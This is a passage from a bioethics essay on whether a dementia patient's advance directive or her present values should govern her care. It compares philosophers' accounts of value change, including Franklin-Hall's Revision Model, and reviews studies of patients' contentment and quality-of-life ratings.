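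Dworkin drew the line at a sense of one's life as a whole. Someone could also set it lower than Jaworska does, and give authority to any patient who appreciates good things in the moment or who, in Shiffrin's terms, can still exercise her will. The line can be blurry without being arbitrary, but it does need to mark a change that matters. People who disagree about why a patient's outlook deserves authority will also disagree about where the line belongs. Valuing is the natural threshold if her outlook deserves authority because she makes judgments that could be right or wrong, and caring is the natural threshold if the reason is that it still belongs to a continuing self.

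Franklin-Hall denies that a concern has authority when the person consciously rejects it, as when someone cannot shake off social rules he no longer believes in. But a person with dementia may stop rejecting a concern that she still has. A woman who spent decades overcoming a craving for approval may now live for compliments, and the caring view has the awkward implication that this craving is part of her outlook.

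On Jaworska's view, a patient's present outlook prevails over her directive while she still cares about something. Once she can no longer care about anything, the surrogate turns to her former values. A contented woman might then get antibiotics in March, when she still looks for the cat, but not in September. Franklin-Hall objects to thresholds partly because they produce reversals like this. Franklin-Hall also asks whether the surrogate should use the values she held before dementia or the last things she cared about while she had it. Using the earlier values is more intuitive, but Franklin-Hall thinks using the later ones fits Jaworska's position better. If the surrogate uses the later ones, her directive might never regain its authority.

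### How a carer could tell

Standard assessments of decision-making capacity do not directly test for valuing or caring. The dominant American model uses four criteria: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum propose adding that ability as a criterion. This would make capacity harder to establish, whereas Jaworska uses the same ability to give authority to patients who lack capacity. Both proposals need a way to detect whether a patient can value.

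Using Jaworska's distinctions, a carer can look at whether the patient returns to the same thing on different days and with different people, and whether failing at it upsets her. The carer can also offer a substitute. If the woman at the day center is just as happy with a purring toy that she knows is a toy, she probably liked the feeling of stroking something soft, but if she keeps asking where the cat is, she probably cares about the cat.

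The values a carer finds in a patient depend partly on how the carer treats her. *Meaningful inclusion of people with dementia in interview research* explains Sabat's view that other people can worsen or ease the effects of dementia by how they treat the person, and his advice that researchers assume the person's behavior has meaning. A patient will reveal few values if nobody asks her about anything. But someone who assumes that every gesture has meaning may see values that are not there. Dresser thought the Massachusetts judges did this when they described Mary Hier's resistance as a plea for dignity. Researchers also lack a common standard. *Reliable Narrators of Experience* describes a review of studies of the self in dementia, some of which looked for a cohesive life story while others accepted any telling of a life story, however short.

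A carer who is unsure whether a borderline patient still has values has good reason to assume that she does. If the carer wrongly concludes that the patient has none, the patient may die of a curable illness against her present convictions, and nobody can undo that. If the carer wrongly credits her with values, she lives on in a state that she once rejected. Dworkin would consider this a real harm, but her surrogate can reconsider when the patient next falls ill.

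### Carter's single question

Carter thinks surrogates should ask what the patient would authentically prefer, given her present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. They should ask this instead of weighing autonomy against beneficence, the duty to do what is good for her.

Carter reaches this proposal by considering how Dworkin could reply to Jaworska. Dworkin could grant that people with dementia express values but deny that those values are genuine. If someone on a powerful hallucinogen announced values that clashed with her whole character, few people would treat them as hers, and dementia also alters the mind. Carter thinks this reply depends on equating genuine values with those that fit the long-standing themes of a person's life, and rejects that view. Therapists sometimes help survivors of sexual violence build a new sense of themselves, and it would be very implausible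 to call that new sense of self inauthentic.

Carter instead adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection. The reflection can be hypothetical, so Carter lets a surrogate do it for the patient. The surrogate should imagine Margo as she is now, but able to reflect on her directive and her present preferences. Because Margo is so consistently happy, Carter thinks she would repudiate the directive rather than her contentment.

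Carter would keep directives as evidence. A patient who depends on others for her medical decisions is exposed to their arbitrary will, and a record of how she understands her own interests gives her some protection. Whether a surrogate should follow a particular refusal then depends on the reason behind it, as Carter's examples show:

| Reason for the refusal | Evidence about the patient now | What the surrogate should do |
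|---|---|---|
| She did not want to live with dementia | She is steadily content | Overrule the refusal |
| She thought double incontinence an intolerable indignity | Nothing suggests that her attitude has changed | Follow the refusal |
| She thought double incontinence an intolerable indignity | Occasional incontinence has not seemed to bother her | Reconsider the refusal |
| She did not want violent resuscitation that would probably fail | Nothing suggests that she minds pain or risk any less | Follow the refusal |

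Carter therefore wants people to discuss their reasons when they plan their care. In the book chapter *Determining the Authentic Interests of People Living with Dementia*, Carter (2025) defends the same principle with more emphasis on power and social status.

Christman required that a person be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation", which would seem to exclude Margo. Carter acknowledges that Christman probably did not intend the test to be used this way. Carter also considers the objection that if Margo were given the ability to reflect, her old worries about the character of her life might return. Carter answers that Margo will always have dementia, so a surrogate can ignore worries that she does not have now and could have only if she were magically able to reflect.

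That answer makes authenticity depend on prognosis. Carter agrees with Dworkin that doctors should refuse the delirious Jehovah's Witness's plea for blood, because he would repudiate it once the delirium passed. If a second Witness made the same plea in an identical state of mind but would never recover, his plea would seem to be authentic by Carter's reasoning. Similarly, the discovery of a cure for Alzheimer's disease could cast doubt on the authenticity of Margo's wish to go on living, even though nothing about her had changed.

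Carter could reply that nothing is at stake if the patient will never be able to repudiate her wish. That is a sensible reason to treat Margo, but it concerns what she will have to live with, so it seems to be more about her good than about which wishes are truly hers. Carter's single question then still partly involves the old conflict between autonomy and beneficence.

### Respect as care for the present patient

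In *Ethics of care challenge to advance directives for dementia patients* (2022), William Choi draws on the ethics of care, an approach to morality that emphasizes relationships and people's dependence on one another. On this account, respecting a patient means caring about the interests she has now, even if she does not form them competently. Choi does not require her preferences to survive any kind of reflection. Choi thinks the usual defense of directives relies on ableist assumptions about people with dementia, whom Choi sees as still writing their own life stories.

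Choi and Norman Cantor, the legal scholar who feared that dementia would "soil" his image, debate an invented case in their article with Young. The patient, Lee, is a former newspaper editor whose advance directive refuses all life-saving treatment once she can no longer read and understand a newspaper. Five years after that point, she depends on others for bathing, eating and toileting and does not recognize her loved ones, but she enjoys music and television. When she catches pneumonia and her doctors tell her that a pill can save her, she says, "I want to keep living", though she does not understand what pneumonia or an antibiotic is. Her daughter Yuna asks the doctors to follow the directive.

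Choi would give Lee the antibiotic, because doctors have a duty not to abandon their patients and ignoring a directive seems a lesser harm than the irreversible death of someone who wants to live. Choi adds that many competent people make important decisions by intuition, and nobody denies that they direct their own lives. The comparison is imperfect, because most of those people could reflect if asked, and Lee cannot.

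Cantor replies that Lee could revoke her directive only if she had some capacity to weigh the values behind it. He also imagines a patient with no directive who resists life-saving treatment and says she would rather die. Doctors who thought the treatment was good for her would not let that remark settle whether to treat her. Cantor concludes that unconsidered remarks in favor of living should have no more authority than unconsidered remarks in favor of dying.

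Choi could answer that, under the ethics of care, doctors should attend to a patient's interests rather than obey her remarks. Lee enjoys her days, so the antibiotic is in her interests, while the patient who says she would rather die may have an interest in living that she does not express. This answers Cantor's argument, but it makes Lee's words much less important and brings Choi close to Dresser's standard of present best interests. Choi's distinctive claim is that Lee is still the author of her life. Choi counts watching television and listening to the radio as possible forms of authorship. If these are enough, almost any conscious patient is an author, and the idea no longer helps explain why some wishes deserve more respect than others.

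An appeal to care also doesn't automatically favor present interests over past ones. Yuna believes her mother would have wanted the doctors to withhold the antibiotic, and she may be asking them to withhold it out of love. People often care for relatives by remembering what used to matter to them. For example, a son might keep his mother's hair the way she always wore it, although she no longer looks in the mirror. Choi can point out that Lee would lose far more if the doctors followed the directive than she would from a haircut. That is a strong reason to give her the antibiotic, but it depends on how much she has to lose, and people who reject the ethics of care can accept it too.

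## When a change of values counts as a change of mind

A woman who becomes a devout Catholic at fifty may tell her family to ignore the instructions she left, as an atheist, for a funeral without a priest. They will normally do as she asks, even if she was an atheist for thirty years and has been a Catholic for one. If Margo has changed her mind in the same way, her imagined directive is out of date. But if she lost a value without ever deciding against it, it is less obvious that her caregivers should disregard it.

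### Why the latest view usually wins

The convert thinks her new values are better than her old ones, or she would not have adopted them. Her relatives may share neither outlook. As far as they can tell, when she was an atheist she would have rejected her Catholic values just as firmly as she now rejects her atheist ones, so they need some other reason to side with the values she holds now.

Franklin-Hall thinks we respect a person's values because they are her judgments about how to live. A person makes up her mind over time, starting from what she thought before. If her relatives weigh her old conclusion against her new one, they ignore the thinking that took her from one to the other. Another possible reason to follow her later values is that people learn as they get older, so their later judgments tend to be better. Franklin-Hall thinks this explains too little, because we follow a competent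 person's settled change of values even when we suspect that her judgment has got worse.

Weighing old desires against new ones would also have strange results. Franklin-Hall imagines a permanently unconscious man who for many years wanted others to keep him alive no matter what, but changed his mind last year. If his doctors weighed his desires by how long he had held them, they would have to keep him alive.

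This explanation gives us a reason to disregard an old value only if the person herself had some part in giving it up. Under Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, a person's present values replace her earlier ones when she is answerable for the change. If she can no longer understand and appreciate why she held an old value, she has not revised it. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The old value still helps determine what is good for her.

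### Who is answerable for a change

Someone is answerable for giving up a value if it makes sense to ask her why she no longer holds it. She need not have decided to give it up. A busy person may let an old ideal fade without noticing, but she is still answerable if she could at any time have thought about it.

A person can reconsider an old value even if she doesn't remember holding it. Franklin-Hall considers the kind of amnesia found in Hollywood films, where an accident erases a woman's memory of her past but leaves her otherwise unimpaired. She had no say in losing her values, but if someone tells her what she used to care about, she can consider whether to care about it again. Her old values therefore have no authority over her. By contrast, a man who damages his brain through reckless driving may be to blame for the crash but not answerable for the values he loses, because he can't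 explain why he no longer holds them.

The test can favor treatment as well as refusal. Franklin-Hall takes from Jaworska the case of Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who thought it wrong to refuse lifesaving treatment for any reason. As Alzheimer's disease eroded his capacity for complex reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded. Now he is grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his old faith, Franklin-Hall would give that faith some weight in deciding what is best for him.

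Appreciating a value requires feeling as well as a grasp of the concept. This makes the test harder to apply, because healthy people also stop feeling drawn to their old values. Franklin-Hall gives the example of Don, who wanted to be a bachelor all his life but finds himself with a wife and child and is deeply satisfied. His former outlook now seems alien to him. Franklin-Hall thinks Don is still answerable, because he can see what was attractive about a life without family duties and how much it might matter to someone. Don and a patient with dementia may differ only in degree, and some patients will fall in between.

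### Mr. Amato's privacy and Ms. Bell's heirlooms

Franklin-Hall applies the model to two everyday problems. Mr. Amato has Alzheimer's and has spent two years in a care home, where he has made friends and enjoys the group activities. His children learn that he walks around the common areas half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The administrators tell them he doesn't seem to mind, so it is easiest not to worry about it. Mr. Amato used to think modesty and privacy were essential to living with dignity.

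Ms. Bell has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with the help of aides. Her daughter Claire notices that family heirlooms are missing and suspects the aides of theft, but discovers that her mother has been giving them to neighbors and friends, and loves doing it. Ms. Bell used to care a great deal about keeping the heirlooms in the family. When Claire reminds her of this, her mother tends to make a joke and change the subject.

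If Mr. Amato can no longer appreciate why privacy mattered to him, the Revision Model implies that privacy is still in his interest. Similarly, Ms. Bell may still have an interest in passing on the heirlooms, but her pleasure in giving them away counts too. On a threshold view like Jaworska's, only one outlook counts at a time. Ms. Bell plainly still cares about making people happy, so her old wish would have no bearing on what is good for her.

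Franklin-Hall finds this hard to justify when the old value and the present ones are unrelated. Ms. Henderson gave part of her income to her church for years and meant to continue for the rest of her life, but because of dementia she no longer understands that commitment. Suppose the donations would not interfere with anything she cares about now, such as her garden. It would be odd if they were good for her only once she had stopped caring about the garden.

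The reversals that a threshold produces also make planning ahead awkward. Suppose Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 and about everything else at 88. On Jaworska's later view, keeping them in the family will be good for her only from 88. But prudent people plan for their future interests, so when Ms. Bell is 85, Claire would already have a reason to protect the heirlooms for her mother's sake.

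Not every old value lasts. A woman who loved city life for its bustle has no continuing interest in it if the bustle now only upsets her. A value also counts for less if it depended on a false prediction. The values most likely to last concern projects that others can finish or protect, ties such as those with grandchildren who visit, traditions the person felt part of, the way others treat her, and ideals she wanted to live by even if she forgot them. A man might, for example, think it important to stay faithful to his wife even if he one day forgets he is married.

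When an old value conflicts with a present one, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the patient as she was just before her impairment, standing beside her present self, observing her life and sympathizing with what matters to her now. We then tell her that she is about to take that person's place and ask what she would want. The healthy Ms. Bell might see how happy her present self is when she hands a neighbor a vase, and ask Claire to save only the few pieces that matter most. Claire could put those away and leave her mother plenty of other things to give. In Mr. Amato's case there may be no conflict, since an aide can help him dress and close his door without taking away anything he enjoys.

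Ms. Bell's joke could mean that the heirlooms no longer bother her, in which case she may have revised her view. It could also be a polite way of hiding that she doesn't understand. Franklin-Hall says that, except in the most severe cases, carers have to talk with a patient about her old outlook before they can reasonably conclude that she no longer understands it.

### Is an unrevised value still hers?

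Hawkins would deny that keeping the heirlooms in the family benefits Ms. Bell now, because she knows about the alternative and prefers it. Franklin-Hall replies with the story of Jay, who abandoned his family 25 years ago and has recently written to his daughter Kate to apologize. Kate leaves a phone message forgiving him. He understands it, but he feels so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins's principle implies that Kate's forgiveness does him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it does, because Jay was not fully himself when he heard it, and what matters is how he would have responded if he had felt better.

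Franklin-Hall sees only "a short step" from there to counting values that a patient with dementia has lost but never revised, but the step is longer than that. Jay still wants his daughter's forgiveness, and his illness only stops him from welcoming it, whereas Ms. Bell may no longer care about the heirlooms at all.

Franklin-Hall also appeals to how people talk. If a devoted grandmother forgets her grandchildren, nobody says that she has changed her mind about how important they are. That is true, but it shows only that she didn't revise the value, not that it still determines what is good for her. In a more helpful example, someone sets out to harm a man with dementia by destroying the manuscript of his last book, which he no longer remembers. Many people will agree that this harms him. But preserving the manuscript, like the sailor's boat, requires no sacrifice from its owner, so the example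 suggests that old values can last, not that they can outweigh much.

### Margo under the Revision Model

Franklin-Hall never discusses Margo and leaves decisions about life and death unsettled, partly because they tend to be stark either/or choices. The Revision Model also concerns only what is good for a person, not her right to decide. Applying it to Margo therefore extends it beyond the cases Franklin-Hall had in mind.

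Margo probably cannot understand the value behind her imagined directive. She seems to pick the pages of a novel at random, so she is unlikely to be able to think about how an ending affects a whole life. If so, she has not revised the value, and under the model it still counts toward her interests, even if Jaworska is right that she has new values of her own. This helps Dworkin, because his argument then need not depend on Margo being unable to value anything.

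But the model also counts her painting and the company she enjoys, and it first applies Franklin-Hall's discounts to the old value. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her refusal counts for little. If she refused because she thought any life with dementia was beneath her, we need the thought experiment to settle the conflict. In it, the healthy Margo watches herself paint circles and greet people whose names she doesn't know, then says whether she would want antibiotics in that woman's place. Some people would relent and others would not. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out that Norman Cantor and den Hartogh recoil from advanced dementia even when they imagine enjoying it. Dworkin did not say enough about Margo's reasons for us to know which kind of person she was.

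Carter starts from the present Margo instead, partly because the earlier Margo did not know what living with dementia was like. Franklin-Hall partly answers this objection by letting the earlier Margo observe that life, and argues that only someone without the impairment can consider both outlooks. But the earlier Margo's values will shape what she sees. A professor who despises dependence might see mainly humiliation in a cheerful woman being helped with her lunch.

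The model is also hard to apply to Margo because her doctors cannot compromise as Claire can. Claire can save some heirlooms and let her mother give away the rest, but doctors must either follow a refusal of antibiotics or override it. Franklin-Hall holds that overriding someone for her own good must at least do more good than harm, and rejects the idea that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones. Letting Margo die would end all her present pleasures and attachments for the sake of one old value. That value might still be important enough to justify letting her die, but the fact that she never revised it doesn't show that it is.

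### Mrs Black and the unimaginable future

If healthy people cannot learn what dementia is like by observing it, they may lack the knowledge to decide about it in advance. Walsh (2020) develops this worry in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, using the case of Mrs Black. She was 85, had mid-stage dementia, and could not recall her family's names or faces. Her nurses thought she was exceptionally happy. When she developed a life-threatening bacterial infection, her caregivers wanted to treat it. Her son objected that she had refused life-prolonging treatment in her advance directive if she ever became unable to recognize her family.

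The Canadian Jewish News reports that the ethicist Marcia Sokolowski created Mrs Black by combining the histories of several residents of care homes in Ontario, although Walsh presents Mrs Black as a real patient. In the newspaper's account, she loves singing along to Frank Sinatra, knows her nurse by name, and greatly enjoys visits from the relatives she does not recognize. The case shows the kind of conflict Sokolowski met in her work, but it isn't evidence of how any one person's preferences changed.

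Walsh relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. Such an experience teaches a person what it is like to be the person she becomes, which she could not have known beforehand, and changes some of what she cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child, fighting in a war and converting to a religion. Walsh argues that dementia is also transformative, because it alters the mental abilities through which a patient experiences her life. On this view, the resulting preferences are legitimate, and doctors should give them moral weight. As Franklin-Hall reads the argument, we cannot simply assume that a patient's preferences changed because her faculties decayed, since living with dementia may have changed them.

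Paul, in *Whose Preferences?*, finds this very plausible. Mrs Black prefers not to have treatment before her transformation and prefers to have it afterwards. No higher-order preference stays constant through the change and settles which of the two should take priority. Paul concludes that there is no time-independent fact about what Mrs Black prefers. People often write directives partly to spare their relatives the burden of guessing. If Mrs Black could not have known what she would want, her family can't rely on the directive to find out, and they should not blame themselves for failing to reconcile her wishes.

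Nothing in the two accounts of Mrs Black's life shows that she now has any preference about antibiotics. Paul infers from her happiness that she prefers treatment. That may be a fair guess about what she would say if she understood the choice, but because her preference has to be inferred this way, her case is more like a conflict between an old preference and her present welfare than a conflict between two preferences.

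Even if she does prefer treatment, it doesn't follow that her present preference should override her past wishes. If no standpoint is neutral between her past and present selves, that gives neither self the better claim. Paul asks whose preferences matter most but does not answer.

Don's case also suggests that transformation is the wrong thing to look for. Becoming a father is one of Paul's own examples of a transformative experience, and it changed what Don cared about. We follow his new values, but the Revision Model can explain this by his ability to say what he gave up. If a brain injury made a devoted father indifferent to his children and unable to see why they had ever mattered to him, the change would be at least as transformative as Don's, yet few people would treat his indifference as his considered view. Franklin-Hall rejects Walsh's claim that we can never reasonably infer what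 caused a change, and finds it especially implausible when someone seems to have stopped caring about loved ones or past projects.

Walsh's argument is stronger as a criticism of what the earlier self knew. It weakens the directive of someone who was trying to predict whether she would find life with dementia bearable, but it has much less force against someone like Cantor, who objects to such a life even assuming he would enjoy it.

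### Persad's defense of directives

Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, argues that the reasons to honor many directives still hold even if dementia is transformative. We can give a patient's new preferences some weight and still give her directive more. Persad also thinks Walsh's cases fall outside Dworkin's argument, which was about severe dementia. Mrs Black is in the middle stage, and patients like her can still express preferences that others understand. Persad finds it very plausible that even Dworkin could honor such a patient's request for pain relief. Patients with severe dementia rarely make such requests, so the choice is usually between the directive and other people's opinions about what is good for them.

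Persad then uses Paul's theory to argue against Walsh. Paul thinks people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they value discovering what their new life would be like. Someone who does not value that discovery has good reason to avoid it, and may write a directive for this reason. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul's approach gives people no way to choose among such discoveries, although a woman may want to be transformed by motherhood but not by emigration or dementia. Persad concludes that on either view, some people are right to want to avoid dementia.

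This shows that a refusal can be rational when a person signs it, which Walsh can accept, but not that it should still govern her care after the transformation. For example, someone might rationally dread having children, then have one by accident and adore the child, and nobody would treat her earlier dread as binding.

Persad also doubts that life with dementia is impossible to imagine. Some dementias are reversible, and people who have recovered from them could tell others what it was like. Their reports would be useful evidence if they remember enough. But a recovered patient has her old abilities back, and probably many of her old values. She might report that she was content and still be horrified by it, which would leave the disagreement between her two outlooks unresolved.

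Persad's practical argument is more troubling for Walsh. People who face dementia cannot choose to live on without it, so their only alternative is to die earlier. If doctors stop honoring directives, some people will end their lives while they still have capacity. *New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. After her dementia diagnosis, a woman named Jane chose to stop eating and drinking, and she died nine days later, in February 2020. She knew that she was giving up some time with an acceptable quality of life. Persad imagines others giving away their possessions in advance, or using an implant that the philosopher Margaret Battin once described, which would kill its owner after a delay.

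How strongly this argument supports directives depends on numbers that Persad does not give. If reliable directives let one person enjoy two more good years before dementia becomes severe, but cause the deaths of several contented patients who would each have lived another two years, the policy may do more harm than good. The argument also gives doctors a reason to follow Mrs Black's directive that does not concern Mrs Black herself, since she can no longer act sooner.

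Walsh cites clinicians' reluctance to follow directives that would harm a patient with dementia. Persad replies that common practice is poor evidence of good ethics, because doctors also commonly treat some groups of patients with bias and fail to discuss costs. Clinicians may be reluctant partly because they prefer to make the decisions themselves. Persad adds that a doctor may not resuscitate a patient against her refusal merely because he thinks she would be better off. Anyone who would let him do so when the refusal comes from a directive has to explain why that case is different. Walsh could best answer that the person who wrote the directive may no longer hold the preference, but that returns us to the question of what counts as giving up a preference.

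### Losing a value and choosing to drop it

The ethicist Karin Jongsma thinks a change of values counts as a change of mind only if the person chose it. Jongsma contrasts a dementia patient with an athlete who can no longer run after an accident and decides to value other things. The patient does not choose what she forgets, so in Jongsma's view the values she has left should not take priority over the ones she expressed before.

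In *The problem of value change*, Anand Sergeant objects that people choose few of their values and get many of them from their parents, their schooling and the people they happen to meet. We respect these values because people affirm them. Sergeant supports this with the case of Carl, who cared for his grandmother while she had dementia. She eventually stopped recognizing him, and after her death he decided that he would not want life-extending care if he ever became unable to recognize his loved ones. Later, a car crash destroyed his memories of her illness. When his physician reminded him of his old wishes, he said that recognizing his family no longer seemed relevant. Carl didn't choose to forget, but his physician should clearly follow his new preference.

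In the second version, Carl develops Alzheimer's disease instead. He loses the same memories but enjoys the birds, the newspaper and the company of other patients. He says life is simpler, but he has learned to enjoy what he has left. Sergeant thinks Carl still values things, and that his present values should prevail here too.

The first version refutes Jongsma's distinction, but it does not establish Sergeant's conclusion about the second version. After the crash, Carl is much like the woman with Hollywood amnesia. He can hear about his grandmother, consider why her illness frightened him and decide that it no longer matters. The Revision Model therefore gives the same answer as Sergeant about the crash, but it does not imply that Carl's present values should prevail once Alzheimer's disease has taken away his ability to consider his reasons. Sergeant also makes the conclusion about the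 second version easier to accept by having Carl compare his present life with his past one. A man who can say that he has *learned* to enjoy simpler things may understand more of his old outlook than Mrs Black does.

Sergeant answers this kind of objection by arguing that autonomy comes in degrees. Patients differ in how well they understand a decision, how much they control it, and how much they plan. A formal test of capacity sets a cutoff on this scale, often an arbitrary one, and a patient who falls below it still has some autonomy for others to respect. Her surrogate should therefore ask what she would want now if she had the capacity to say it. This is an unusual form of substituted judgment, since surrogates normally ask what the patient would have wanted before she lost capacity.

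The point about degrees is right, but it supports only giving a patient's present values partial weight, not letting them defeat a decision she made with full capacity. Sergeant's view also has a problem at the end of the disease. Once a patient can no longer value anything, Sergeant would follow her directive only if it agrees with her present interests. Her earlier decision therefore never prevails against her present good, and it is hard to see what authority it has left.

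### Desires about one's own desires

In *Dementia, advance directives, and second-order volitions*, Hirmiz (2026) sides with the earlier self in most cases. The argument uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A smoker has one if he craves a cigarette but wants his desire to quit to win. Hirmiz thinks the earlier self's preferences should take precedence particularly when the patient can no longer form such volitions and can no longer meaningfully repudiate her earlier values.

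A patient can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose she craves sweets, is ashamed of the craving, and wishes it didn't rule her. She can still form a second-order volition, but she may be unable to understand why she once signed a directive. Under the Revision Model, only her understanding of the directive would matter. Franklin-Hall also doubts that desires about desires have any special authority in themselves. They seem to have it because a person who forms them is usually asking what is worth wanting. If she isn't, her desire about a desire has no more authority than any other desire.

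The test is more plausible as an account of who can cancel an old decision than of whose wishes matter. Few healthy people have ever formed a desire about their desire to stay alive, and a four-year-old cannot form one, but nobody thinks their wish to live is unimportant. Unlike the child, Margo made an earlier decision that conflicts with her wish to live. Hirmiz therefore also needs to claim that a decision remains binding if nobody has repudiated it.

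Pope and colleagues make a related argument about patients with advanced dementia who asked in advance not to be fed by hand. If such a patient opens her mouth for the spoon, they argue, she has not revoked her directive, because she would have to understand what she was revoking. She has not changed her mind either, because she only wants food and has formed no new attitude toward living on with advanced dementia. This is convincing about what her gesture means, but a hungry patient has a claim to food whether or not she has changed her mind.

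### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the four tests to the convert and to three of the patients, assuming that none of the three can still understand the reasons behind her old wish. "Stated" marks a conclusion the test's author draws about that case. The other verdicts come from applying the tests for comparison and should not be attributed to the philosophers.

| Case | Revision Model (Franklin-Hall) | Transformative experience (Walsh) | Capacity to value (Sergeant) | Second-order volitions (Hirmiz) |
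|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent convert | Follow the new values | Follow the new values | Follow the new values | Follow the new values |
| Ms. Bell | Count both her old wish and her joy in giving (stated) | Give weight to her joy in giving | Let her give the heirlooms away | Probably keep the heirlooms in the family |
| Mrs Black | Count both; the answer depends on why she refused | Give weight to her present preferences, which favors treatment (stated) | Treat her | Probably follow the directive |
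| Margo | Count both; the answer depends on why she refused | Give weight to her present preferences, which favors treatment | Respect her present values, which favors treatment (stated) | Probably follow the directive |

All four tests let the convert revise her funeral plans, so her case cannot help us choose among them. Ms. Bell's case is more useful because most people would want Claire to honor her mother's old wish in some way without spoiling her mother's fun, and only the Revision Model directly explains why both the wish and the fun matter. This is a reason to accept that model's account of what changing one's mind requires, though people may be more willing to honor the old wish because so little depends on it.

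Under the model, the decision for Mrs Black and Margo depends on the reasons behind the refusal. In her directive, Mrs Black mentions only losing the ability to recognize her family. If she dreaded being cut off from them, her delight in their visits shows that what she feared has not fully happened, and the healthy Mrs Black might well ask for the antibiotics. If she thought that a mother who does not know her own son has lived too long, her delight would not reassure her. Someone signing a directive could remove much of this doubt by stating whether her refusal still holds if she is happy. She would still be deciding about a kind of happiness she had never experienced, so the weight of her answer depends partly on how well healthy people can foresee it.

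## What studies show about contentment, foresight and public judgment

Someone who writes that her refusal should stand even if she is happy with dementia may be planning for a likely outcome or a remote one. Firlik described only one patient, but surveys of psychiatric symptoms give a rough idea of how many others could be as content as she was.

### How many patients are like Margo?

In *Prevalence of depression, anxiety, and apathy symptoms across dementia stages*, Leung, Chan and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 41 percent of people with moderate dementia had depression, 41 percent had anxiety, and 59 percent had apathy, a loss of interest and motivation. The rates for mild dementia were only slightly lower. The figures for severe dementia are much less certain. The anxiety estimate of 37 percent is almost useless because its confidence interval runs from below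 zero to 82 percent.

Given these rates, between 18 and 59 percent of patients with moderate dementia have neither depression nor anxiety. The figure would be 18 percent if no patient had both conditions, and 59 percent if every patient with one also had the other. If the conditions were unrelated, it would be 35 percent, but they often occur together, so the true figure is probably higher.

A patient can be free of depression and anxiety without being happy. Apathy can look like contentment to a visitor. A man who sits quietly and asks for nothing may be enjoying very little, even if he isn't suffering. Margo, who painted every day and liked company, doesn't fit that description.

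Other studies give somewhat different results. *Prevalence of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Community-Dwelling Dementia Patients*, a 2021 review of patients living at home, found depression in about a third of patients at every stage. Anxiety rose from 30 percent in mild dementia to 42 percent in severe dementia, and agitation or aggression rose from 26 to 56 percent. Estimates also depend on how severe symptoms must be to count. *Possible and Probable Dementia and Depressive/Anxiety Symptoms in U.S. Older Adults* (2025) found moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety in about 22 percent of people with probable dementia. Reasonably content patients are therefore probably common, though few may be as happy as Margo, and nobody who signs a directive can count on being content.

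### What patients and their relatives report

Researchers can also ask patients to rate their own lives, often with the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale, which has 13 items scored from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 studies in which patients and people who knew them answered the same questions. On this scale, patients' total scores averaged 34.7, and those from relatives and carers averaged 30.4. These totals work out to about 2.7 per item for patients, a little below "good" (3), and 2.3 for the others, a little above "fair" (2). *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, an analysis of 1,330 European cases, reports similar averages of 33.2 and 29.8, but poor agreement about individual patients. These averages do not show how many patients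 consider their lives good.

The gap between patients' ratings of their own lives and other people's ratings grows as dementia advances. Engel and colleagues found that patients rated their lives higher than did relatives and carers giving their own opinion, by 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate dementia and 1.28 in severe dementia, though the last figure rests on only four comparisons. *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients* (Schiffczyk, Romero and colleagues, 2010), a smaller study of 137 patients, found no clear link between the severity of dementia and patients' ratings of their own lives, but the gap between patients' and carers' ratings was larger when patients' mental abilities were worse.

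Patients' ratings of their quality of life might stay stable because patients adjust to their losses, or because they become less able to notice the losses or answer the questions. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their quality of life reliably. As dementia advances, failing memory, attention and insight make their answers harder to trust.

Poor insight does not make a patient's enjoyment less real. A woman who has forgotten that she used to read Proust may overestimate her abilities and still be right that she is having a nice afternoon. But if she answers "good" to every question, her answers are no evidence of how she feels, and her carers have to rely on her behavior, as Dresser proposed for pain.

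Relatives are not neutral judges either. Engel and colleagues report that patients tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare the patient with the person she used to be. A carer's own mood and exhaustion may also affect the rating. When researchers asked relatives and carers to answer as the patient would, their ratings differed from patients' own by 0.25 standard deviations overall, compared with 0.53 when they gave their own opinion.

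Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different standards. A daughter who compares her mother with the woman she used to be judges her by standards close to those her mother held when she signed her directive. The daughter's low rating may reflect her mother's old critical interests rather than present misery. As long as the patient can understand the questions, her own rating is usually better evidence of whether she enjoys her life.

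### Do treatment preferences stay the same?

A directive may be many years old by the time anyone uses it. Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018), in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, note that people may want different treatment when they are ill than when they are healthy, and cite a study of how a hospital stay affected people's preferences. They also say that preferences can change in dementia through "response shift", a change in how someone evaluates her own condition. But the paper they cite for this, by Jongsma and others, describes such shifts in dementia patients as implausible in its title. The evidence that illness can change preferences is therefore better than the evidence that dementia changes them through response shift.

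A person who changes her mind while still competent can rewrite her directive, so such changes don't count against Dworkin's view. To learn how often signers do this, researchers would have to follow them from signing until they lose capacity. Experiments on healthy people can answer the narrower question of how firmly people hold to a refusal when they learn more about the situation it covers.

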